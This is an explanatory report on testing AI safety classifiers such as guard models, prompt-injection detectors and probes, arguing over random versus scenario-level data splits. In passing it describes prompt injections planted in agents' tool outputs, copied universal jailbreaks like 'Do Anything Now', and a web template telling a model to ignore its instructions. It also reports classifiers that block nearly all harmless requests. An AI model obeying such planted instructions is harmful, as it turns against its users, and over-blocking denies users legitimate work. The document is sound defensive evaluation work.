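# Why splitting safety benchmarks by scenario rather than by example changes conclusions

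## How safety classifiers are trained and tested

A safety classifier is a model that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Companies run one alongside a language model because training the language model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. Developers train the classifier on labelled text, hold some of that text back, and report how well the classifier labels the held-back items. They usually choose these items at random, one at a time. But safety datasets contain many variations of the same request, so a random split leaves text similar to the test items in the training data. Some researchers therefore hold back whole groups of related items, or whole datasets, and their scores can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier.

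### Guard models, detectors and probes

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to check a user's prompt, an assistant's response, or both against a written safety policy. When it flags a prompt, the operator can block the request, log it or send it for review, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains for a guard that checks only prompts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-copied example from Meta. The model receives a list of unsafe categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's side or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. Meta's in-house red team labelled its data, 13,997 prompts with responses, by hand. Newer guards use far more data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from Alibaba with 1.19 million training samples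 and a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would allow and others would not.

A prompt-injection detector is a small classifier with a narrower job, which is to screen each tool output before an AI agent reads it. The agent reads emails, calendar entries and web pages on a user's behalf, and an attacker who can write into one of these can plant instructions there. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a setting in which a flag either removes the output or stops the task until a human has looked at it, so a false alarm keeps the agent from finishing the task. One detector, PIGuard, gave its top score of 1.00 to a plainly harmless message from a banking tool saying that a password had been updated.

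Probes work on activations instead of text. Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report on the probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest design takes the activation vector x_j of each of the n tokens in a prompt, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

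score = (1/n) · Σ_j (w · x_j)

The probe then adds a constant, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. The language model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a version that takes only the activations at the last token of the user's message.

Training fits the adjustable numbers in each of these classifiers to labelled text, which any of them can end up memorising. scikit-learn's *Cross-validation*, a guide that accompanies a Python library for machine learning, points out that a model that just repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on its training data and be useless on anything else. Developers therefore keep back some of the labelled text as a test set. They often keep back a further portion, the validation set, for choices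 such as where to put the threshold. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between the training, validation and test sets. They also give the validation and test sets different mixes of material, so that nobody tunes the threshold on the conditions of the final test.

### How one request becomes many rows

In this report, an example is one labelled row of a dataset, containing either a prompt or a prompt with a response. A scenario is the request, situation or template used to make several examples. A source is the dataset or generating process that scenarios come from.

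Suppose a dataset builder includes the harmless question "How do I kill the weeds between my patio stones?" because the word "kill" could trigger a crude filter. The builder writes three paraphrases, one of which replaces "kill" with "get rid of", then puts each of the four wordings into three framings: the bare question, a line of dialogue in a story about a gardener, and the last turn of a longer chat. The builder sends all twelve prompts to five language models and records the answers. Some recommend boiling water, some recommend a hoe, and one model refuses because it misinterprets the question. This adds 60 rows to the dataset, all based on the same question about weeds.

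In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise harmful model responses. To get enough responses, they ran 9,968 source prompts through 16 language models. They delivered the prompts in four ways: directly, broken into innocent-looking parts, by gradual escalation over a conversation, and inside a benign context such as a piece of fiction. They also used two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. This produced 563,216 prompt-response pairs, an average of about 56 per prompt. The team ran eight of their fourteen collections through every combination, which yielded about 99 pairs per prompt, but only sampled the other six, which yielded between five and six.

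Datasets also grow in other ways. BeaverTails, an older and widely used collection of questions and answers, has 333,963 annotated rows but only 16,851 unique prompts and 99,734 unique question-answer pairs (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*). Each prompt has about six answers on average, and each pair appears more than three times on average because several crowdworkers labelled it, so some rows are word-for-word identical. The Qwen Team started from seed prompts, had language models write similar ones, and translated material into 15 more languages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, took 1,000 safety cases and built up to five versions of each: a prompt, a response, a conversation, a log of one agent's actions and a log of several agents working together.

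A guard that recognises a request only in English, or only as a direct question, is not much use, so there are good reasons to include the same request in different languages and phrasings. But the number of rows in a dataset can be a poor guide to how many different situations it covers.

### Four ways to divide twelve rows

The table below is a toy dataset with four scenarios of three rows each. Two scenarios are safe and two are unsafe, and they come from three sources, P, Q and R. A fold is the portion of the data that serves as the test set in one round, and the last four columns show which fold each method might assign the row to.

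| Row | Scenario | Source | Form | Label | Random 2-fold | Group 2-fold | Stratified group 2-fold | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: patio weeds | P | plain request | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A: patio weeds | P | paraphrase | safe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A: patio weeds | P | story dialogue | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B: wine stain | Q | plain request | safe | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
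| 5 | B: wine stain | Q | with one model's answer | safe | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | B: wine stain | Q | with another model's answer | safe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | C: fake bank email | P | plain request | unsafe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | C: fake bank email | P | paraphrase | unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | C: fake bank email | P | film script | unsafe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | D: threatening letter | R | plain request | unsafe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
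| 11 | D: threatening letter | R | translation | unsafe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | D: threatening letter | R | end of a long chat | unsafe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In random k-fold cross-validation, the researcher shuffles the rows and divides them into k folds of equal size. The researcher trains the classifier on all folds but one, scores it on the remaining fold, and repeats until every fold has been the test set once. The reported score is the average over the k rounds. With a single random split, the researcher trains and tests only once. Inan and colleagues split their rows this way, using three quarters for training and a quarter for evaluation. Stratified cross-validation, which Fomin uses with five folds, keeps the ratio of safe to unsafe rows roughly equal across folds.

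In the toy table, each of the four scenarios has rows in both random folds. Some mixing is expected, because a random split of these twelve rows into two folds of six keeps all four scenarios whole only about once in 154 tries. When each group has more rows, mixing is close to certain. If a prompt has 56 rows and there are five folds, then for any row in the test fold, about 44 of the other 55 rows from its prompt will be in the training data. Researchers also get this mixing by default, since scikit-learn's convenience function for splitting a dataset in two cannot take groups into account.

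Group k-fold assigns whole groups of rows to folds, using a grouping key (a rule or identifier) to decide which rows belong together. In medical data with several samples per patient, the key would be the patient's number. Here it is the scenario letter, which produces a scenario split. Each group appears in the test set exactly once across all the folds, according to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* page, and never in both the training and test sets in the same round. Jeon and colleagues divide their data this way, with the question as the key, because a classifier could otherwise pick up on features of a question it had already seen in training.

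Group k-fold assigns scenarios to folds without using their labels. In the toy table, it puts scenarios A and B, both safe, in fold 1 and the two unsafe scenarios, C and D, in fold 2. In one round, the classifier would train only on safe rows and be tested only on unsafe ones. Stratified group k-fold also keeps every group whole, but within that limit it preserves the share of each label in each fold as closely as it can, according to scikit-learn's *StratifiedGroupKFold* page. In the table, it pairs A with D and B with C, so each fold has three safe and three unsafe rows. With real data, the balance is only approximate because groups differ in size and can't be split.

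Leave-one-dataset-out splits the data by source. Fomin defines it as training a classifier on all of the datasets D_1 to D_K except D_i, computing its score on D_i, and repeating this for every i. The toy dataset needs three rounds. When P is held out, the classifier trains on B and D and is tested on A and C. When Q is held out, the test set has only safe rows, so the researcher can count false alarms but can't measure detection. When R is held out, the test set has only unsafe rows, so the researcher can measure only detection.

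One-sided sources like Q and R are common. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's evaluation, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Fomin therefore reports results for each dataset separately and also pools the predictions from all the rounds into one overall score. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also trains probes with one dataset left out at a time. Only four of its 13 datasets contain both kinds of prompt, and it scores each malicious set against a shared pool of benign prompts. A score from a pool depends partly on what else is in the pool, which matters when comparing figures across papers.

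### F1, AUROC and detection at 1% false positives

Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe and 900 safe items, and a classifier at some threshold produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (100) | 80 caught | 20 missed |
| Safe (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes |

Plain accuracy is 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. That sounds good until one notices that a classifier that never flagged anything would get 90%. Safety researchers therefore prefer measures built around the unsafe class. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier catches: 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80/125 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

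F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 depends on both the threshold and the mix of safe and unsafe items. With 9,000 safe items instead of 900, the same error rates would produce 450 false alarms, and F1 would drop to about 0.25. F1 also depends on labelling conventions. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user conversations, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) when "controversial" counts as unsafe and 82.8 when it counts as safe.

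AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. If two unsafe items score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe items score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe item scores higher in five of the six unsafe-safe pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The ratio of safe to unsafe items does not affect the expected value, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing test sets.

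A classifier with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions. Jeon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for one of their classifiers, but its F1 on their held-out benchmarks is 0.547. Nearly half of its flags on those benchmarks are false alarms, and it misses 42% of the harmful rows. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set a probe's threshold using broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, then applied it to harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The probe blocked 69 of 70.

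Detection at 1% false positives is the share of unsafe items a classifier catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of safe items. In the worked example, this threshold reduces the false alarms from 45 to 9. If 48 unsafe items still score above it, detection at 1% false positives is 48%. Liu argues for this measure because an agent's tools return harmless text far more often than hostile text. Small error rates also add up over a task with several tool calls. In Liu's tests, one detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs at its default setting, enough to stop 69.1% of tasks.

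The measure has its own weaknesses. One of Liu's test sets has 585 harmless outputs, so the threshold depends on the five or six that score highest. Liu also sets the threshold on the same harmless items used in the evaluation, whereas an operator in deployment has to set it before the traffic arrives. Liu acknowledges that this makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are.

Any measure a researcher reports is supposed to predict how the classifier will do on examples it has not seen. Every method in the toy table tests on unseen examples, but they differ in what is new. A random split tests on new rows, many of them from scenarios already in training. Group k-fold tests on new scenarios from familiar sources, and leave-one-dataset-out tests on a new source. To choose among them, a researcher has to guess whether traffic after release will contain new examples of familiar scenarios,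 new scenarios from familiar sources, or examples from new sources.

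## The case for splitting at random by example

Researchers who defend random splits argue that a score should describe performance on the data a classifier will meet after release. If that data comes from the same population as the training data, the score on a random test set is an unbiased estimate of that performance. On this view, similar examples on both sides of the split do no harm, because the classifier will also meet examples in real use that resemble its training data, and removing them would make the test harder than real use.

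Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, turn this argument into a theorem. They allow for data that come in clusters, such as many measurements from each of several cities. Cross-validation is unbiased, they show, if

P(held-out fold, remaining folds) = P(new data, training data)

The condition is that the held-out fold must be statistically related to the rest of the dataset in the same way that the new data will be related to the training set. The rows don't have to be independent. Random cross-validation meets the condition when the new data come from clusters already in the training set, but not when they come from new clusters. For a guard model, a fifth wording of the question about patio weeds belongs to an existing cluster, while a first question about wasps starts a new one. The theorem covers squared error, a measure for numerical predictions, but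 *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) extends the analysis to classification measures, including the share of wrong labels.

### Copied attacks

The case for splitting at random is most plausible for attack prompts, because attackers copy them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a reusable text that a user can combine with any harmful request to get a model to comply. People share these texts online, so a detector that recognises a popular one is useful even if it has learned nothing more general.

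For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to chatbots built on OpenAI's models. Many of the jailbreak prompts in these conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times, and 531 users sent the one known as "Do Anything Now". Prompt injections on the web look even more repetitive. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) confirmed 15,387 injections in web pages and server responses, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template, which tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

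These counts show that copying is common, but they don't give the share of attacks that would already be in a detector's training data. Zhao and colleagues counted only the seven prompts they had singled out. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrasings, so they would have missed attacks worded differently. A single site can also repeat one template on hundreds of pages. Neither count covers harmless traffic, the source of false alarms.

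### Arguments from medicine, mapping and language processing

Medical researchers had this dispute after Saeb and colleagues called for keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains three separately signed pieces, and only the one by Max Little, a mathematician, argues against that rule.

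Little considers data in which each recording is made by picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's own range of values. The recordings cluster by person, yet each is an independent draw from one overall mixture. A random split leaves the same mixture on both sides, whereas a split by person gives the two sides different distributions, so its score no longer estimates the error on the mixture. His example uses speech recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he plots, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, while successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average).

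Little accepts that a flexible classifier can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease. He thinks researchers should find and remove that confound, because changing the split leaves it in the data. If all the healthy people in a dataset were younger than the sick ones, a classifier could detect age instead of disease and still score well on patients it had never seen. He suggests running both kinds of split and treating an unexpected gap between their scores as a warning.

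The weak point in Little's model is the assumption that the next recording comes from the same mixture of people, because a clinic that diagnoses newcomers will mostly see people who are not in the dataset. In the second piece, Gaël Varoquaux bases the split on the tool's intended use. The test should hold out whole patients if the tool will diagnose new ones, but if it will follow a known patient over time, the test should hold out that patient's later measurements and leave the earlier ones in training. Both cases apply to a guard model, since some of its traffic is copied and some is new.

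Ecologists have a similar argument about maps. They often measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a few hundred places, train a model, and predict the rest of the map. Because nearby places resemble each other, many researchers hold out whole blocks of territory or exclude training points near each test point. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, tested this practice on a 928 by 1,642 km region of the Amazon. They had a biomass value for every square kilometre, so they could compute a model's true error. They drew 500 training samples of 500 points under each of three sampling designs. When the points were spread randomly or evenly over the region, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased. Both spatial methods overstated the error under every design. The exclusion method ignored all training points within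 350 km of the test point, which for a point near the centre removes about a quarter of the region.

In the same experiment, however, random cross-validation was too optimistic when the training points were clustered, because every test point had close neighbours in the training data and most of the map did not. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the simulation with two more designs. In one, the model had to predict a separate region, and even the spatial split was too optimistic. They conclude that random splits suit randomly scattered data, that spatial splits suit prediction in new territory, and that most real cases lie in between. They recommend choosing folds so that test points are as far from the training points as the locations where the model will be used.

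In language processing, the alternative to a random split was a shared standard split. For years, researchers compared part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on the same sections of the *Wall Street Journal*. This risks favoring taggers that happen to suit those sections. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained six taggers on 20 random splits. The Stanford tagger beat the LAPOS tagger by a statistically significant margin on the standard split, but on only one of the 20 random splits.

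Their case for random splits supports comparing systems, not trusting the scores themselves, and it assumes that rankings stay the same when the test set changes. They found slightly higher scores on the random splits and suspected that shuffling individual sentences was the cause. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and only once in the test set, and shuffling sentences would even out such differences.

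Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* with seven language tasks, each with a fresh sample of text that a user would reasonably expect the system to handle. Random splits overstated performance on the fresh sample in all seven, by widely varying amounts. A part-of-speech tagger removed 96% of a random baseline's errors under random splits and 93% on news from another agency. For a classifier that detects swapped words, the figure fell from 81% to 45% on a different collection of books. Another news agency is a different population, so a defender of random splits could object to the comparison, but that objection would mean accepting that the score applies only to text from the original source.

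### What grouping costs

Holding out whole scenarios has a drawback even for researchers who want to know about new ones, because the test set covers fewer scenarios. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows, 20 from each of 50 scenarios, and a researcher holds out 200 rows for testing. A random split takes those rows from nearly all 50 scenarios, about four from each, while a scenario split takes them from only ten.

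This matters because errors tend to bunch. A guard that misreads one wording of a question will often misread the others too. The standard error of the measured accuracy, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is roughly

SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

where p is the accuracy, n is the number of test rows, m is the number of test rows per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two rows of the same scenario. With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.3, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points for the random split and 7.3 for the scenario split. If the guard always got a scenario entirely right or entirely wrong, the scenario split would amount to ten yes-or-no trials, and its standard error would be 12.6 points.

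Running all five folds tests every row once and removes most of this difference, but it requires training five classifiers. A team that can train a large guard model only once is left with the full difference. Holding out a single group at a time is also risky. Little argues that individuals differ so much that the resulting estimates vary widely, and Varoquaux recommends test sets of 10% to 20% of the data, repeated over many splits.

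Grouping also unbalances the labels, since all the rows of a scenario often share one label. If half of the 50 scenarios are unsafe and the researcher picks ten at random for the test set, the unsafe share will be 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, about 29% of the time. With a random split of rows, it would usually be within six or seven points of 50%. Precision and F1 depend on this share, so they will vary between folds even if the classifier is equally good on all of them. Stratified group k-fold helps, but according to the scikit-learn documentation, its method of assigning groups one by one can produce unbalanced folds even when perfectly balanced folds are possible.

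Unlike these problems, the last one pushes the score in one direction. Developers usually train the classifier they release on all the scenarios they have, but in five-fold scenario cross-validation, each trial classifier is trained without a fifth of them. According to scikit-learn, five- or ten-fold cross-validation can overestimate error when a classifier is still improving quickly with more data. A random split withholds just as many rows but leaves almost every scenario represented in training. If one of the scenarios is a jailbreak that thousands of people copy, a scenario split measures how a classifier handles it without having been trained on it, even though the released classifier will have been trained on many examples of it.

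### A worked example with 70% repeated traffic

Suppose a guard correctly labels 96% of new rows from scenarios in its training data and 76% of rows from new scenarios. A random split would predict an accuracy of 96%, and a scenario split would predict 76%. If 70% of the traffic after release repeats known scenarios, the accuracy in deployment is

0.70 × 96% + 0.30 × 76% = 67.2% + 22.8% = 90%

The random split's estimate is 6 points too high, and the scenario split's is 14 points too low. The table shows how these errors change with the share of traffic that repeats known scenarios.

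| Traffic from known scenarios | Accuracy in deployment | Error of random split (96%) | Error of scenario split (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 point too high | 19 points too low |
| 70% | 90% | 6 points too high | 14 points too low |
| 50% | 86% | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 20% | 80% | 16 points too high | 4 points too low |

By this measure, the random split is the better guide whenever more than half of the traffic repeats known scenarios. But when 70% of the traffic does, the guard makes mistakes on 10% of items. The random split predicts 4%, which is too low by a factor of 2.5, and the scenario split predicts 24%, which is too high by a factor of 2.4. The two splits would be about equally misleading to an operator deciding how many human reviewers to hire.

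An operator who runs both splits, as Little suggests for other reasons, needs only the share of traffic that repeats known scenarios to combine the two accuracies. This assumes that known scenarios appear in traffic in the same proportions as in the dataset, and that new scenarios are about as hard as the held-out ones. If the share differs between attacks and harmless requests, the operator has to calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

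### Benchmarks are seldom samples of traffic

The argument for random splits holds only if the test population matches deployment. Wadoux and colleagues apply this condition strictly to maps. They prefer to test on a fresh probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. They treat random cross-validation as a fallback whose accuracy nobody can check without such a sample.

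Safety datasets are rarely close to a probability sample of traffic. Jeon and colleagues' dataset has about 56 rows per prompt because of how the team built it, and it would have that many even if no real user ever repeated a request. A random split of such data gives an unbiased estimate of performance on more rows produced the same way. But the data is a clustered sample, and the mapping experiment found that random cross-validation was too optimistic for clustered samples.

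Outside researchers can't easily do better. Piet and colleagues write that testing on model providers' traffic would be the most accurate approach, but that privacy restrictions rule it out. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that records of real use are mostly proprietary, so researchers are left with curated collections that usually differ from real use. A provider with its own logs, however, could label a random sample of recent traffic and get an estimate that meets the theorem's condition, at least while the traffic stays the same.

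Traffic does change, though perhaps slowly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it for nine months, during which the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector still caught more than 94%, which fits the claim that most attacks repeat older ones. But no one could have predicted the 27-fold increase in misses from a random split of the first month's data. The stream of attacks was also partly simulated. The team drew many of the jailbreaks from an archived website, in proportion to their user votes, so real traffic could change at a quite different speed.

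## The case for holding out whole scenarios

Holding out whole scenarios tests whether a classifier can recognise an unsafe request when its training data contains no other version of that request. A random split can't test this, because if a dataset has several rows per scenario, a classifier that has only memorised each scenario's label will get a nearly perfect score.

### How a memoriser scores 99.9%

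Suppose a dataset has 200 scenarios with five rows each. Half of the scenarios are unsafe, and all five rows of a scenario have the same label. A developer trains a classifier on a random 80% of the rows and tests it on the rest. The classifier only memorises, so it repeats the label of any scenario in its training data and guesses for any other scenario.

Each test row has four siblings (other rows from the same scenario). Each sibling has about a 20% chance of being in the test set as well, so the chance that none of the four is in the training data is about

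0.2⁴ = 0.0016

The memoriser therefore gets 99.84% of the test rows right by matching them to training scenarios and half of the rest right by chance, for an accuracy of 99.92%. It would get 50% on new scenarios, and a scenario split would show this because no test row would share a scenario with a training row.

The figure of 0.0016 is slightly too high, since every sibling in the test set leaves less room there for the next one. Guignard, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2024), in *Some combinatorics of data leakage induced by clusters*, derive an exact formula that also covers groups of unequal size. For this dataset it gives

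(199 × 198 × 197 × 196) / (999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.00154

The simpler version is close enough for the table below, which keeps the 80/20 split and changes the number of rows per scenario.

| Rows per scenario | Test rows with a sibling in training | Memoriser's accuracy, random split | Memoriser's accuracy, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 98% | 50% |
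| 5 | 99.84% | 99.92% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% |

A single paraphrase of each request is enough to raise the memoriser's score from 50% to 90%.

Real classifiers memorise some things and learn others. For any classifier,

random-split accuracy = c × K + (1 − c) × N

where c is the share of test rows with a sibling in training, K is the accuracy on those rows, and N is the accuracy on new scenarios. Take the guard from the earlier worked example, which has a K of 96% and an N of 76%. With five rows per scenario, a random split gives 0.9984 × 96% + 0.0016 × 76%, or just under 96%. If half of the rows came in fives and the other half had no siblings, c would be about 0.5 and the score would be 86%.

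A random split overstates accuracy on new scenarios by c × (K − N), where c is the share of test rows with siblings in the training set, K is accuracy on those rows, and N is accuracy on new scenarios. The gap is large only if most test rows have siblings and the classifier does much better on those rows. A guard with a K of 78% and an N of 76% would lose at most two points under a scenario split. But a developer who runs only a random split of a dataset like this one has almost no rows for estimating N.

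Real traffic also repeats known scenarios, as defenders of random splits can point out, but c doesn't measure how often. It depends on how many versions of each request the dataset's builder writes. Suppose the builder starts with one row per scenario, where this guard would score 76%, and adds one paraphrase of each. The random-split score rises to 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 76% = 92%, even if the guard handles new requests no better and its users behave as before.

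Guignard and colleagues give a real example from farming. An analyst wants to predict the yield of six varieties of winter wheat, using three repeated measurements of each variety in each of 23 environments. The method finds the k most similar observations in the training data and averages their yields. Random five-fold cross-validation picks k = 1, so the model copies the yield of the single closest match. That match is often a repeat measurement under identical conditions, so the mean squared error is only 89. In six environments absent from the training data, the error is 636, more than twice the 304 that comes from predicting the average yield every time. The random split made the model look more accurate than it was and led the analyst to choose the setting that memorises most. Developers who tune a guard on randomly held-out rows run the same risk.

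### Why 1,000 rows can be worth 294

Grouping matters even when nobody trains anything. A company that tests an existing guard on a public benchmark has no split to choose, but it still has to decide how much to trust the result. Because errors bunch within scenarios, extra versions of a request add less information than new requests would. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

for n rows with m rows per scenario, where ρ is again the correlation between errors within a scenario. The denominator is the factor by which bunched errors increase the variance, which is the square of the standard error. For 1,000 rows in groups of five with a ρ of 0.6, the denominator is 3.4, so the rows carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. With a ρ of 1 they would be worth 200, one for each scenario. For a guard with 80% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±2.5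 points to ±4.6.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a version of this correction for language model benchmarks that doesn't require equal groups or a known ρ. The clustered standard error is

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. A pair adds to the error if both scores are above average or both are below it. If scores within groups are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error is right.

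Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The table's last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | What a group shares | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | a passage of text | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | a maths question, in ten languages | 1.88 | about 700 |
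| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | a passage of text | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

MGSM is the most like a safety dataset, since guard developers also translate their prompts. Its effective size of 700 is far below 2,500 but well above 250, so the translations add some information, which is a reason to keep them in the benchmark and correct the error bars. The three ratios also differ a lot, and nobody could have predicted them from the group sizes alone.

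The correction can change whether one model appears better than another. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model scores 75.3% on MGSM and another scores 78.0%. If the 2,500 questions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly 0.7 to 4.7 points, and the second model would be clearly better. With errors clustered by question, the interval runs from −0.7 to 6.1, so the lead could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does these calculations. The methods are decades old, but evaluation reports usually give the ordinary standard error, if they give one at all.

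Clustering also makes estimates from a scenario split less precise than those from a random split of the same size. But if accuracy is 20 points lower on new scenarios than on known ones, a random split will overestimate accuracy on new scenarios by nearly 20 points, and adding more rows from the same 50 scenarios won't fix that.

### Patients who appear on both sides

Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine, where phones and wearable sensors take many recordings of each patient. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with the walking speeds of four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With ten recordings of each person, a random split gives 100% accuracy, because every recording at 0.4 metres per second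 comes from the same healthy person. Holding out one person at a time gives about 50%, because the classifier misjudges the slower healthy person and the faster patient. In their reply to Little's criticism, printed in Little and colleagues, they add that a small study with a random split could "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

They then ran both kinds of split on real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while doing six activities, such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs, which produced 10,299 recordings of 2.56 seconds each. The task was to identify the activity. With a random split, the error was about 2% however many people were in the data. With a split by person, it was 27% for two people and two folds, 9% for 30 people, and about 7% for 30 people and 30 folds.

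The 27% is a poor measure of leakage, because with two people and two folds the classifier trains on just one person. With 30 folds it trains on 29 of the 30 people, and the errors are 7% against 2%, still more than a threefold difference. This difference is more surprising than the walking-speed example, because everyone did all six activities, so knowing who someone was would not reveal the answer. The classifier presumably benefited from having seen how that person sits or climbs stairs. Guard datasets can leak in the same way when a scenario has both safe and unsafe rows, for example one prompt paired with both a harmful answer and a refusal.

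The true error isn't known for real data, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated data. Each simulated patient had ten features that combined the effect of the disease, an offset specific to that patient, and noise that varied between recordings. They trained classifiers on 4 to 32 patients and tested each classifier on ten newly generated patients. Splitting by patient gave an error estimate close to the error on the new patients, while splitting at random gave one that was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of patients grew, because individuals are harder to tell apart when there are more of them. Little called this a toy model built to show the flaw. The simulation includes personal offsets by design, so it can show how the bias arises but not how common it is.

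The same paper includes a review of 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phones or wearable sensors. Of these, 28 split recordings at random, and their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% for the studies that split by patient. The studies dealt with different conditions, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Researchers cited both groups about equally often, which suggests that readers were not discounting the lower error rates.

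### Two authors wrote most of the hate speech

Hate-speech detection is much closer to what guard models do. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two detectors whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94 out of 100 on a popular collection of tweets. They recovered 14,949 of the tweets and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. They calculated that a classifier that recognised only those two users would get an F1 of 87.

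They found other leaks before they looked at who wrote the tweets. One team had derived its numerical representations of words from the whole dataset, including the test tweets and their labels. The other had made three copies of every hateful tweet before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes lowered the average F1 across classes from 93.1 to 73.1 for one detector and from 94.5 to 79.6 for the other.

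Arango and colleagues understate how much the copying could help a classifier. They calculate that with 15% of the data in the test set, a hateful tweet has a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and test sets, and conclude that a classifier that only looked for copies would get an average F1 of 66. But most of the remaining 62% of tweets have no copy in the test set, so they can't count as misses. A hateful tweet in the test set lacks a copy in training only if its two other copies are also in the test set, which happens about 0.15² = 2.25% of the time. The classifier would therefore get an F1 of about 99.

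When they put all of an author's tweets on the same side of the train-test split, the detectors' F1 fell to 43.9 and 34.9, averaged over three ways of dividing the authors. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which distinguished sexist from racist tweets. The scores also reflect very narrow training data. In one of the three divisions, three people had written all the hateful tweets in the training set. One detector found only 15% of the hateful tweets by other people, and the other found 3.5%.

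The next experiment shows how much of the drop came from the narrow training data. Arango and colleagues limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second collection. The new dataset had 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before, but its hateful tweets came from many more people. With the data split by author, the same detectors reached F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8, so they could handle unfamiliar authors reasonably well after training on a wider range of them. A random split of the original tweets had hidden the need for more varied authors in the training data.

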